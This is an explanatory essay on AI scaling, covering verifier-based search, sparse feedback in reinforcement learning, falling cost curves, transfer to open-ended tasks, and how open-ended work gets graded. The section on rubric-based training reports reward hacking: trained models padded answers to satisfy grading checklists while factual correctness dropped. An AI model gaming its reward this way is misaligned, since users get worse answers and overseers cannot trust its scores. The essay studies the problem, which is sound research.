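Extra attempts help only if something can pick out the right one. In Brown and colleagues' tests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct found the correct answer to 82.9% of the MATH problems at least once in 100 attempts, and to 98.44% in 10,000. But without the answer key, someone must choose one answer to submit. The researchers tried choosing by majority vote, by a reward model that scores each solution, and by a vote weighted by those scores. The method that improved most between 100 and 10,000 attempts went from solving 40.50% of the problems to 41.41%.

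Voting fails on hard problems because the correct answer is rare. If 10 out of 10,000 attempts are correct and 2,000 share the same wrong answer, voting selects that wrong answer, and more attempts make this outcome more certain. A proof checker would find the 10 correct ones immediately. Extra computing for search therefore helps much more in formal mathematics and programming than in work without a reliable check. This alone would make AI look strongest on checkable tasks, even if training worked equally well on all tasks.

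An imperfect check is more likely to accept at least one wrong answer as the number of attempts grows. If each wrong program has a 1% chance of passing a weak set of tests, the chance that at least one of 250 passes is 92%, by the same formula as before. Brown and colleagues also found that 11.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same code.

More attempts also don't help when the answer key is wrong. Brown and colleagues drew 128 school math problems from GSM8K, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct solved all but one. It failed that one in all 10,000 attempts because the answer key was wrong.

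### What a model learns when it mostly fails

A model trained with a verifier learns by comparing several answers to the same question, so it learns nothing when every answer is wrong. The next table shows how often all the answers in a group of eight are wrong. Its last column gives the information in each right-or-wrong verdict, in bits. One bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when yes and no are equally likely.

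| Success rate | Attempts for an even chance | Groups of eight with no success | Information per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.4% | 1 bit |
| 10% | 7 | 43% | 0.47 bits |
| 1% | 69 | 92% | 0.08 bits |
| 0.1% | 693 | 99.2% | 0.01 bits |

At a success rate of 1%, only about one in 13 groups of eight answers contains a success the model can learn from. Larger groups contain a success more often, but they take more computing. With groups of 64, the model has to write eight times as many answers per group, and all of them still fail in 53% of groups. Whatever the group size, the model has to write an average of 100 answers for each success.

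In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares this with ordinary language-model training. In *pretraining*, the first stage, a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text and is then given the correct one. Each token provides at most about 16 bits of information early on, and about three bits later, when the model can already predict most of the text. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model may write 10,000 tokens to solve a competition problem, or more than a million for a long software task, before it receives a single verdict, which provides at most one bit. Ord concludes that RL provides between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information than pretraining for the same computing.

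At a success rate of 1%, a verdict on even a moderately long answer of 10,000 tokens provides 0.08 bits of information. Per token, that is about 370,000 times less than late pretraining provides.

Ord acknowledges that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that a bit about whether an answer is correct may be more useful than a bit about the wording of an online comment. Developers can also give partial credit, which provides more information per answer. DeepSeek's R1-Zero gained 62 points on the AIME competition from right-or-wrong verdicts on 5.3 million training answers, which contained at most 5.3 million bits, or about two-thirds of a megabyte. The base model must already have contained most of the mathematics it needed, and training mainly made it use this more reliably. If so, RL should take little computing when a model already has the right method and a lot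 when it doesn't.

OpenAI's figures for two of its models also show that RL can greatly improve capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 predicted text about equally well after pretraining but scored 127 and 149 on capability. If these scores are on Epoch's index, as they appear to be, the difference equals about 20 months of progress at the usual rate. Lorica attributes much of the difference to RL.

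Such a gain can come both from the training itself and from the longer answers that a trained model can write. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates that matching the benefit of 100 times more test-time compute takes about 10,000 times more RL compute. The main evidence is a pair of graphs from OpenAI's launch of o1. Increasing test-time compute a hundredfold raised the AIME score from about 20% to about 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to about 66%.

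In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI accepts that RL helps largely by making longer answers useful, but doubts the 10,000-fold figure. The graphs behind that figure have few points and no numbers on the horizontal axis. A later training method also produced gains more than twice as steep as GRPO's, though at a much smaller scale, so the estimate may describe early RL methods better than current ones.

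Developers can avoid some of the waste by training the model on problems it solves about half the time and moving to harder ones as it improves. This works well for mathematics competitions, which have problems at every level. The method is harder to apply to an unsolved research problem if nobody knows which easier problems would lead up to it.

### When a model has less to recall

Chollet describes a language model as a store of millions of small programs, from which it fetches the one that fits the prompt. A problem that matches a stored program takes one attempt or a few. For a new problem, the model must search for a combination of programs that it hasn't seen before.

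Suppose a solution has ten steps, and the model gets each familiar step right 95% of the time. If all ten steps are familiar, it solves the problem in about 60% of attempts. If three are new and it has to guess each from ten plausible options, the success rate drops to 0.07%, and the model needs almost 1,000 attempts for an even chance of solving the problem. Each further new step makes the search nearly ten times longer. In terms of Chollet's definition of intelligence, if *n* bits of the shortest solution are missing from the model, a blind search may have to try 2^n possibilities.

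The search is much shorter if the model can check each step separately. With three new steps and ten options for each, it has to try at most 30 options instead of 1,000 combinations. A proof checker that points to the first faulty step allows this, as does a game that shows the effect of every move.

The early record on ARC-AGI-1 fits this account. Simple programs that tried large numbers of possible rules solved up to half of the puzzles years before GPT-4o, which had far more knowledge, solved 5%. Chollet guessed that o3 searched through possible chains of reasoning, probably with another model to judge them. o3 wrote about 335,000 tokens per puzzle when it made six attempts and 57 million when it made 1,024. At a price that ARC Prize applied later, this cost about $26 and $4,560 per puzzle, compared with the roughly $5 that the foundation had paid people.

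Even these 1,024 attempts reduced failures by less than the power law in the earlier example would predict. With an exponent of 0.3, the failure rate should have fallen from 24.3% to about 5%, but it fell only to 12.5%, which implies an exponent of about 0.13. Faulty puzzles can't explain much of the difference, since later models have scored 98.5%. A likelier reason is that o3 had to choose an answer without an answer key. According to ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, systems that sample many chains of reasoning choose between them by voting or a similar method. Chollet also pointed out that o3 reasoned in ordinary language, so it couldn't run its proposed rule on the examples, as it could have run a program.

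o3 also differed from earlier models in more than the amount of computing it used. Chollet argued that no amount of extra computing would have given GPT-4 a score like o3's. OpenAI had trained o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize did not know how much this contributed to the score.

### What the same score costs a year later

These figures all describe the price of a higher score on a single date, but the price of a fixed score falls quickly over time. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about five million to reach the same score, Epoch AI reports. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, so the total price fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. Epoch's rough estimate of the general trend is a fivefold to tenfold fall each year.

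The fall has several causes. Developers can train a small model to imitate successful reasoning that a large model found through an expensive search, which can make later answers cheaper. They also train models to reason more concisely, and the chips and the software that runs the models improve.

A better model can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed to solve a problem. If a new model raises the success rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, the formula for repeated attempts gives an even chance of solving the problem within seven attempts instead of 693. If the price per attempt stays the same, the cost falls about a hundredfold.

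Scores rise with spending. On any given date, raising a score further is expensive, but better models reduce the cost of reaching any given score. Epoch AI describes training in a similar way, with new software reducing the computing that a given capability requires. Suppose that halving the failure rate takes ten times as much computing today, and that the price of any given score falls tenfold a year. A laboratory that waits a year can then halve its failures without spending more.

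Price comparisons over time need care. In mid-2025, ARC Prize put the cost of o3's six-attempt run at $200 per puzzle. It later put the cost of the same run at about $26, because it had switched to another model's price list. By mid-2025, OpenAI had released a different version of o3 that cost $0.50 per puzzle but solved only 60.8% of the puzzles. Spending more did not guarantee a better score, since o3-pro cost $4.16 per puzzle and solved 59.3%.

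New problems can also be cheap from the start if the model can recall most of what it needs. GPT-6 Astra's physics calculations in TheoPhysEval cost less than $3 each on average, and nearly all of them were correct. The answers were new, but much of the method was familiar.

Falling prices may also overstate how cheap AI is becoming. Epoch AI notes that small models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well on benchmarks and tend to be more brittle elsewhere. Ord's concern about running costs still applies to the newest capabilities, because a developer can spread the cost of training over all its users but pays for test-time compute with every answer. A problem that no model has solved also has no earlier price from which to measure a decline.

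METR (2026) proposes measuring an *expenditure horizon* for open-ended improvement, such as making a program run faster. This is the budget at which an AI system and a human achieve the same improvement. If the AI makes quick progress with the first $1,000 and little after that, while a human keeps making progress, their results will be equal at some larger budget. The expenditure horizon would show how far extra spending on AI remains worthwhile, which can't be learned from the falling price of matching an old score.

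### When more thinking costs less

Using more computing per step can reduce the total cost. OpenAI lets users set how much reasoning its models do before they respond. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the private ARC-AGI-3 games at six reasoning settings, with both of its official harnesses.

| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost (rounded) | Provider Adapter: score | Provider Adapter: cost (rounded) |
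|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,800 | 96.7% | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,200 | 98.0% | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,100 | 98.4% | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,700 | 99.9% | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,300 | 98.4% | $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,100 | 98.6% | $17,300 |

In the Standard harness, Astra scored 27.5 points more at maximum effort than with none, at about half the cost. Maximum effort probably cost less because the model has to reread the state of the game at every move, and it needs fewer moves when it thinks first. A model that doesn't understand the game keeps trying until it reaches the limit of five times the human baseline.

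The Provider Adapter reduced costs further by letting the model keep its earlier reasoning. On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter than with the Standard harness. Much of the computing in the Standard harness evidently went into repeating earlier reasoning. Some of the computing used on hard problems may therefore be due to a wasteful procedure rather than the problems themselves.

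Astra was still expensive compared with people. Its cheapest run cost about $315 for each of the 55 games, while the human testers received about $13 per game they attempted and another $5 if they completed it. The test measures efficiency by moves rather than money, and Astra used fewer moves than most of the testers.

### Algorithms and computing

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the growth in capabilities in recent years has come mostly from better algorithms rather than additional computing. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. Outsiders can't check these figures, but they would explain how capabilities can rise faster than computing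 budgets.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, points to the same pattern in public data. The length of task that models could complete had been growing about tenfold a year, while computing had grown three- to fourfold a year in the past. The post attributes the difference largely to RL, which started as a very small share of training compute and so could grow quickly without adding much to the total. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a large share of training compute. Epoch's capability index showed no slowdown by November 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 was clearly above the earlier trend. However, the index and METR's measure need not slow down at the same time.

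Pretraining also seems to have improved faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examine OpenAI's figures for how badly its models predict unseen text from the company's own codebase. The error, measured as log-perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The faster rate is based on less than a year of data, and more computing, not just better methods, can reduce the error. But if models start RL with more knowledge, they should solve more of the training problems at least occasionally, so the sparse feedback that worries Ord should matter less.

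In these comparisons, "algorithms" includes training data as well as training methods. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with public datasets and training recipes from different years between 2019 and 2025. The newer data reduced the computing needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and the newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Their largest models used 10^19 operations, ten million times fewer than Kaplan's 10^26, so the proportions may differ for frontier models. Their tests were also fairly easy, and better data may help less with problems that nobody has written about.

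We also can't fully separate algorithms from computing. Kaplan calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to test new ideas. Some ideas also produce big gains only in large models. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a method that saves 10% of the computing in a small training run but makes a very large one four times as efficient. A company that discovers the method and then builds a much larger model will credit the algorithm with the whole fourfold gain, although most of it appeared only because the company had more computing.

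Davidson suggests correcting for this by testing the new methods on the previous year's computing budget. The example again uses invented numbers. Suppose a company trains its 2026 model with 3 × 10^25 operations, and its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 to match it. The new methods then appear about 3.3 times as efficient. The company could train a smaller model with the 2026 methods on the 2025 budget of 10^25 operations. If the 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 to match that model, the gain without any extra computing is 2.5-fold. Davidson expects the correction to be small for companies that measure their progress every few months, and calls on them to publish the data.

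## Whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to open-ended ones

Most benchmark scores come from tasks that a program can check, so they are a good guide to performance on open-ended work only if skill at checkable tasks carries over. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, states that every capability the company can measure "has so far followed the same curve", including "squishier" ones like code quality and success on open-ended tasks. Toby Ord replied that AI improves faster at checkable tasks and that its performance on other tasks may level off at a lower point.

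So far, open-ended skill could be either heading for a lower ceiling than checkable skill or only lagging behind it. Suppose that scores on checkable tasks follow a logistic curve towards 100%, while scores on open-ended work follow one that levels off at 60%. When the checkable score is 12%, the open-ended score is 7%. If open-ended work instead followed the same curve as checkable tasks, half a unit of progress behind, its score would be almost the same, at 8%. When the checkable score reaches 88%, the open-ended score would be 53% in the first case and 82% in the second. We therefore can't infer much about where a curve will end while it is still rising steeply.

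### Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. These tasks have no clear specification, and the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. In one, a routine upgrade had started to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging flag that caused the crashes, reproduced the problem and confirmed a fix. The request was vague, but the result was easy to check because a job either crashes or runs. The 76% is therefore better evidence that Claude can handle vague instructions than that it can do work whose quality people would dispute. The figure also relies on a Claude model's judgment of which sessions succeeded.

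The evidence on code quality comes from the opinions of Anthropic's staff, who do not all agree. Many think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

Anthropic also tested research judgement, using 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Claude saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which knew how the session had ended, compared the proposal with what the researcher did. It preferred Opus 4.5's proposal in 51% of cases and the later Mythos Preview's in 64%. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time. Claude has evidently improved, but the 64% comes from cases selected because the researcher had made a mistake. Anthropic acknowledges that large gaps remain in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue.

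### A gap within software engineering

In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from early 2026, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt compares AI performance on different kinds of software engineering (SWE) work. For tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need no new ideas, such as writing a replacement for an existing program, he estimates that the time horizon at a 50% success rate is about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. He had expected it to be about four times as long. On tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies, he thinks the horizon is a third to a half as long as on METR's.

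Multiplying these figures gives a gap of 40 to 60 times between the easily checked tasks and typical company work. Greenblatt puts the doubling time of METR's horizon in 2025 at about three and a half months. At that rate, the horizon would grow by a factor of 40 to 60 in 19 to 21 months. All these numbers are one person's rough estimates, and Greenblatt considers a factor well above 100 plausible for the easy tasks.

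His explanation is that a check helps the model while it works, not only in training. The model can write a set of tests, run its program, fix whatever fails and repeat this for weeks, so a bad decision rarely ruins the project. Greenblatt orders tasks by how much of this is possible:

- The model can check its own work cheaply.
- Developers can check the result for training, but the model can't easily check it while working.
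- The result is hard for anyone to check.

He thinks performance drops much more between the first level and the second than between the second and the third. If so, most of the gap comes from working without feedback rather than from a failure to transfer what training taught. The lack of feedback would also slow down a human programmer who could never run the program.

Greenblatt also describes a weakness that is slower to improve, in "taste" and "judgment", meaning the ability to make sensible choices when the right one isn't obvious. In his own trials, an automated set-up did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on each of two large software projects, though the code quality was low. On an AI research task that was also easy to check, it made between a few days' and a bit over a week's progress, because it was poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue.

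He suspects that taste comes mainly from pretraining or from reinforcement learning in the same field, and that it carries over poorly between fields. Pretraining had been improving two to three times more slowly than AI overall. If he is right about where taste comes from, the faster pretraining progress that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found in OpenAI's 2026 figures should have improved it.

### Whether writing levels off lower

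*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* offers some support for Ord's lower plateau. It applies Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index to benchmarks for code, mathematics, question answering and writing. The highly saturated mathematics benchmarks all have nearly perfect top scores. Most writing benchmarks have top scores well below the maximum, although the leading models' scores are mostly close together. Natural Questions and QuAC, two question-answering tests with more ambiguous questions, show the same pattern.

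The paper explains this with a *reliability ceiling*, the share of the uncertainty about the desired output that the request removes:

ceiling = [H(Y) − H(Y | X)] / H(Y)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before seeing the request X, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose a reader might want any of 16 equally likely stories, which is 4 bits of uncertainty, and the request narrows them to four, leaving 2 bits. The ceiling is (4 − 2) / 4, or 50%. If adding the reader's past favourites to the request narrowed the four to two, the ceiling would rise to 75%. The last bit might depend on the reader's mood, which more context would not settle.

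This explains well why one reader's verdict on a story is hard to predict, but it doesn't show that models will write worse than people, because a human author given the same request faces the same limit. Readers may also be happy with any of the 16 stories, just as a programmer accepts any code that works. A top score of 80% on a writing benchmark may only mean that the judge is strict.

### An experiment on transfer

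Models trained for mathematics usually differ from models trained for conversation in both the tasks and the reward used in training. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately. They trained versions of a small base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, each on 5,000 prompts with the same learning algorithm. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions with known answers from many academic fields, or ordinary chat requests. The reward came either from a verifier that compared the final answer with an answer key, or from a reward model that scored the whole reply without seeing the key.

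The table shows the base model and six of the eight versions. MATH500 and AIME test mathematics, and HumanEval tests programming. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use open-ended requests, and their scores show how often an AI judge prefers a model's replies to those of another model.

| Training prompts and reward | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
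| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many fields, verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Many fields, reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half mathematics, half chat, reward model | 78.6 | 12.9 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Chat training improved mathematics and programming almost as much as training on mathematics with a verifier did. The verifier-trained models did slightly better on AIME, which has the hardest problems, but stayed far behind on open-ended requests. More data of the same kind did not help. Another model, trained with a verifier on 46 times as many prompts, scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval and 65.0 on Arena-Hard.

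A reward model alone wasn't enough either. Compared with the verifier, it raised the AlpacaEval score by only 4.4 points on mathematics prompts, but by 12.7 on the many-field questions. Correct replies to a competition problem can't differ much in quality, so the model had little to learn from the reward model's scores there.

Still, a good deal carried over from mathematics. Training with the verifier produced about 70% of the Arena-Hard gain that chat training produced, and 45% of the AlpacaEval gain. Much of this may come from simply learning to give orderly, complete answers. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *QUBRIC*, provide a way to check this because they started from a 32-billion-parameter model that already conversed well. Its average score on legal, moral and narrative reasoning was 56.4 before mathematics training with a verifier and 56.1 after. Training on format rules that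 a program can check, such as length limits, raised the score on a test of such rules from 84.0 to 89.4 but lowered the Arena-Hard score from 71.0 to 63.8. DeepSeek's reasoning stage had similarly mixed effects on open-ended requests.

*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) also found that training only on mathematics generalised poorly to open-ended tasks, while training on open-ended data improved performance in mathematics. More than one research group has therefore found this asymmetry, though all of these models are small by current standards. Yin and colleagues repeated their main result at 8 billion parameters, but they used short replies without extended reasoning, and each training run took about three hours, much less than at frontier laboratories.

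Transfer between checkable tasks is easier to demonstrate than transfer to open-ended ones. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that training Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 programming tasks improved its pooled results on six outside programming benchmarks. The gain remained significant on the benchmarks released after the researchers had collected the training tasks. Transfer also depends on which strategies training rewards. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) argues that problems whose steps can be worked out with certainty encourage careful derivation, which carries over to harder problems better than other strategies do.

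### New abilities or more reliable old ones

One possible reason chat training improves mathematics is that the base model already had the skill, and almost any sensible reward makes it use that skill more often. The best-known test of this idea is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models before and after RLVR, giving them many attempts per problem.

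Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, the model solves A in 80% of attempts and never solves B. Its average score on one attempt rises from 6% to 40%. But with 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model solves only A.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Trained models solved more problems when given one or a few attempts, but base models solved more when given tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts per problem on Minerva, a mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version. Lucky guesses explain little of this, because when the researchers read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, they found at least one with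 valid reasoning for 24 of them. Models trained on a stronger model's written solutions did go beyond what their base models could solve.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, confirmed the result for ordinary RLVR, which lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 0.5 percentage points on average. They then identified the problems each model could rarely or never solve, showed the model a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of them, and resumed reinforcement learning. After three such rounds, the share was 9.8 percentage points above the base model's. The examples gave the model its first successes on problems where it had always failed, and RLVR needs successes to learn from, but the new methods may have come from the teacher.

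*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR can create new abilities by itself, because it improves simple steps that the model then combines. If a solution takes 30 steps and the model gets each right 60% of the time, it succeeds about once in 4.5 million attempts. If training raises each step to 95%, it succeeds in 21% of attempts. The base model could already do every step, but it would almost never have solved the whole problem. On long tasks, then, making existing skills more reliable can amount to creating a new ability. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, takes a similar middle position, that RL sharpens what a model can already do and may produce new behaviour near the edge of its competence.

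This helps explain the asymmetry in transfer. Several kinds of reward can bring out mathematical skill a model already has, including a reward model that tends to score sound reasoning higher. A mathematics verifier gives a clear solution and a clumsy one the same score, so it does not reward better writing.

### Turning a judgement into a checklist

If skill does not carry over well enough, developers can try to train models directly on open-ended work. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) proposes learning a reward from expert writing. A more common method is to use a *rubric*, which *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing a model's output.

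Suppose someone asks why a full bottle of water cracked in the freezer. A rubric might have three criteria:

- The answer explains that water expands when it freezes because of hydrogen bonding (weight 3).
- The answer advises leaving some space in the bottle (weight 1).
- The answer blames a fault in the glass (weight −1).

A model judge decides whether each criterion applies. Ignoring signs, the reward adds the weights of the positive criteria the answer meets and the negative criteria it avoids, then divides by the total weight. An answer that explains the expansion, leaves out the advice and doesn't blame the glass earns (3 + 0 + 1) / 5 = 0.8. The training algorithm uses this number in place of a verifier's one or zero.

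The criterion about hydrogen bonding comes from Zhang and colleagues, who contrast it with the more general "provides a scientifically accurate explanation". A judge can apply the specific criterion by reading the answer, but needs to know the physics to apply the general one. Specific criteria are hard to write for broad questions, so the researchers rewrote their training questions as concrete scenarios. A model trained on these scenarios gained 5.5 points on Arena-Hard's hard prompts and 7.3 on its creative-writing prompts. It also gained an average of 6.3 points in legal, moral and narrative reasoning, where mathematics training had brought no improvement. Rubric training on the original, broader questions lowered the hard-prompt score by 2.4 points. Each transfer result comes from a single run.

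### Learning the checklist instead of the task

An answer to the question about the bottle could include the right explanation, the advice, and five false statements that the rubric doesn't mention. It would earn the full reward, more than a short, accurate answer without the advice. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studies both this problem and the simpler one of judges who misapply a rubric.

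The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with its answers graded by either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Each time the training judge ruled that the model had newly met a criterion, three frontier models checked the verdict. With the weak judge, the share of these verdicts that all three rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. Typical errors were giving credit to an answer that met only half of a two-part requirement or only implied a claim.

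A stronger judge did not solve the problem of an incomplete rubric. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the frontier models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On seven-point scales, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

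About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for avoiding faults. This imbalance is a plausible cause, since it is much easier to list what an answer should contain than every way it could go wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this explanation by changing the weights, and no doctors compared the two sets of answers as a whole.

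Changing the rubric during training can help a model keep improving at open-ended tasks. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, had a small model compare pairs of its own stories and added a new criterion every 100 updates, with half the total weight on the newest. With a fixed rubric, the model's win rate against its original version levelled off at 55 to 65%. With the changing rubric, it kept rising, reaching about 75% after 1,300 updates, and human readers preferred the new stories 70.5% of the time. The original model could also pick better-than-average stories from among its own, so even in fiction, judging can be easier than writing.

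### Why some grading errors do little harm

A model can still improve in training when its judge makes many mistakes. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained small models on medical, legal and financial questions with a range of judges. Models trained with one cheap judge, Gemma 4 26B, scored on average only one point below those trained with the best judge in each setting. They achieved 95% of the available improvement, and the grading cost 98.8% less than with frontier models. A judge's agreement with the frontier models did not reliably predict whether it would train the best model. But very weak judges did harm, and one left a 1.7-billion-parameter model well below its starting score.

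Random errors by a judge matter less in training than consistent ones. If a judge reverses 30% of its verdicts at random, good answers still pass 70% of the time and bad ones 30%. Good answers therefore get more reward on average, so training still improves the model, but more slowly. If the judge always accepts answers that merely mention the right topic, however, training will produce more such answers. Mahmoud and colleagues found consistent errors of this kind.

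The two studies also measured success differently. Plesner and colleagues scored the trained models with rubrics from the same benchmarks used in training. A model that learned to satisfy the rubric at the expense of overall quality would still have scored well, so their result shows that a cheap judge can apply a rubric adequately but doesn't establish that the rubric is a good target.

### How much of the gap is poor measurement

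The size of the gap depends heavily on which AI model judges the replies. When Yin and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash judge the same replies in place of their original AI judge, the chat-trained model still beat the mathematics-trained one, but its lead on AlpacaEval shrank from 31 points to 13. We can be fairly confident that chat training helped more than mathematics training with open-ended requests, but much less confident about the size of the difference.

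It is even harder to tell whether a model is further ahead in mathematics or in writing. A score of 79% on MATH500 means that the model solved 79% of the problems, while the same score on Arena-Hard means that a judge preferred its replies to those of an early GPT-4 model 79% of the time. Against a stronger opponent, the Arena-Hard score would fall without any change in the model. We cannot test Anthropic's common curve or Ord's lower plateau by comparing such scores directly.

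Poor measurement can also exaggerate or hide a gap between checkable and open-ended skill. Inconsistent judges can make writing scores level off early, as wrong answer keys do with science scores, which would make open-ended progress look worse than it is. Rubrics that reward completeness make it look better than it is, since scores can rise while the answers get worse.

Difficulty in measuring performance explains less of the gap Greenblatt describes, because that gap is within software engineering, where people can usually check whether a program works. Models do worse there when they can't test their own work or when success depends on choosing a good idea. A better benchmark would measure those weaknesses more accurately but not remove them. In conversation and fiction, some of the gap comes from what developers have chosen to train on, since even small models improved considerably once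 the reward included the quality of their replies.

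## How open-ended work is graded without an answer key

The cheapest way to grade open-ended work without an answer key is to show people two answers and ask which they prefer. Chatbot Arena collects these votes from its visitors, who get to use the models in return.

### Votes from the public

The site's formula for turning votes into strengths is the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which a model's chance of winning is its share of the two models' combined strength. Its rating is a logarithm of its strength π, on a scale borrowed from chess:

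rating = 400 log₁₀ π + constant

A model that leads by 400 points is therefore ten times as strong and should win 10 out of 11 comparisons, or about 91%. With a lead of 100 points it should win 64%, and with a lead of 10 points only 51.4%. This is the same logistic curve as in the first section, with an opponent in place of a question. The scale has no top, so a better model can always get a higher rating, as long as voters notice that it is better.

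When people vote on which of two models gave the better answer to a hard question, they often can't tell which answer is correct. Suppose one model is always right and another is always wrong, but only a fifth of voters can tell. If the rest choose at random, the correct model wins 60% of the votes and leads by 70 points on the Elo scale. Voters also tend to like long, neatly formatted answers. If 70% of the voters who can't judge the content choose the wrong model for its style, that model wins 56% of all votes and leads by 42 points.

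These numbers are invented, but more votes would not fix the problem they illustrate. A site can estimate how many points length adds and subtract them. That helps, but it also penalises answers that are longer because they are more complete. Selective publication of results, which Singh and colleagues documented, also distorts the ratings.

### Blind comparison by professionals

People who do a job for a living are better judges of work in it. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that OpenAI built on this idea. The benchmark covers 44 well-paid, mostly digital occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and OpenAI published 220 of them. In one, an audio technician must draw a one-page stage plan for a touring band, showing where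 every microphone, amplifier and monitor speaker goes.

Another professional in the same occupation then reads the request and ranks the person's and the model's finished work without being told which is which. In 2025, graders considered the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, at least as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* later reported rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7.

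This kind of grading is expensive. A grader took 109 minutes on average to assess a piece of work for the first time, which costs about $86 at typical wages. Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine comparisons per task, or 1,980 for each model. At that rate, grading one model would take about 3,600 hours and cost about $170,000. The real figures were probably lower, because graders could rank several pieces of work together.

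Customers have to check the work too. An average task takes a professional 404 minutes. GPT-5 was 90 times faster, but the speedup fell to 1.12 times when the researchers added the time for a professional to review its work and redo whatever fell short. Even a flawless, instant model would make the work only 3.7 times faster if every piece still needed a 109-minute review.

The professionals also disagreed with one another. Their agreement was 71%, on a measure that gives half credit when one grader calls a tie and the other picks a winner. This disagreement limits how high a model can score. Suppose there are no ties, one piece of work in each pair is truly better, and each grader independently picks it with probability *q*. Two graders then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals 0.71 when *q* is about 0.82. A model whose work was better every time would therefore win only about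 82% of comparisons.

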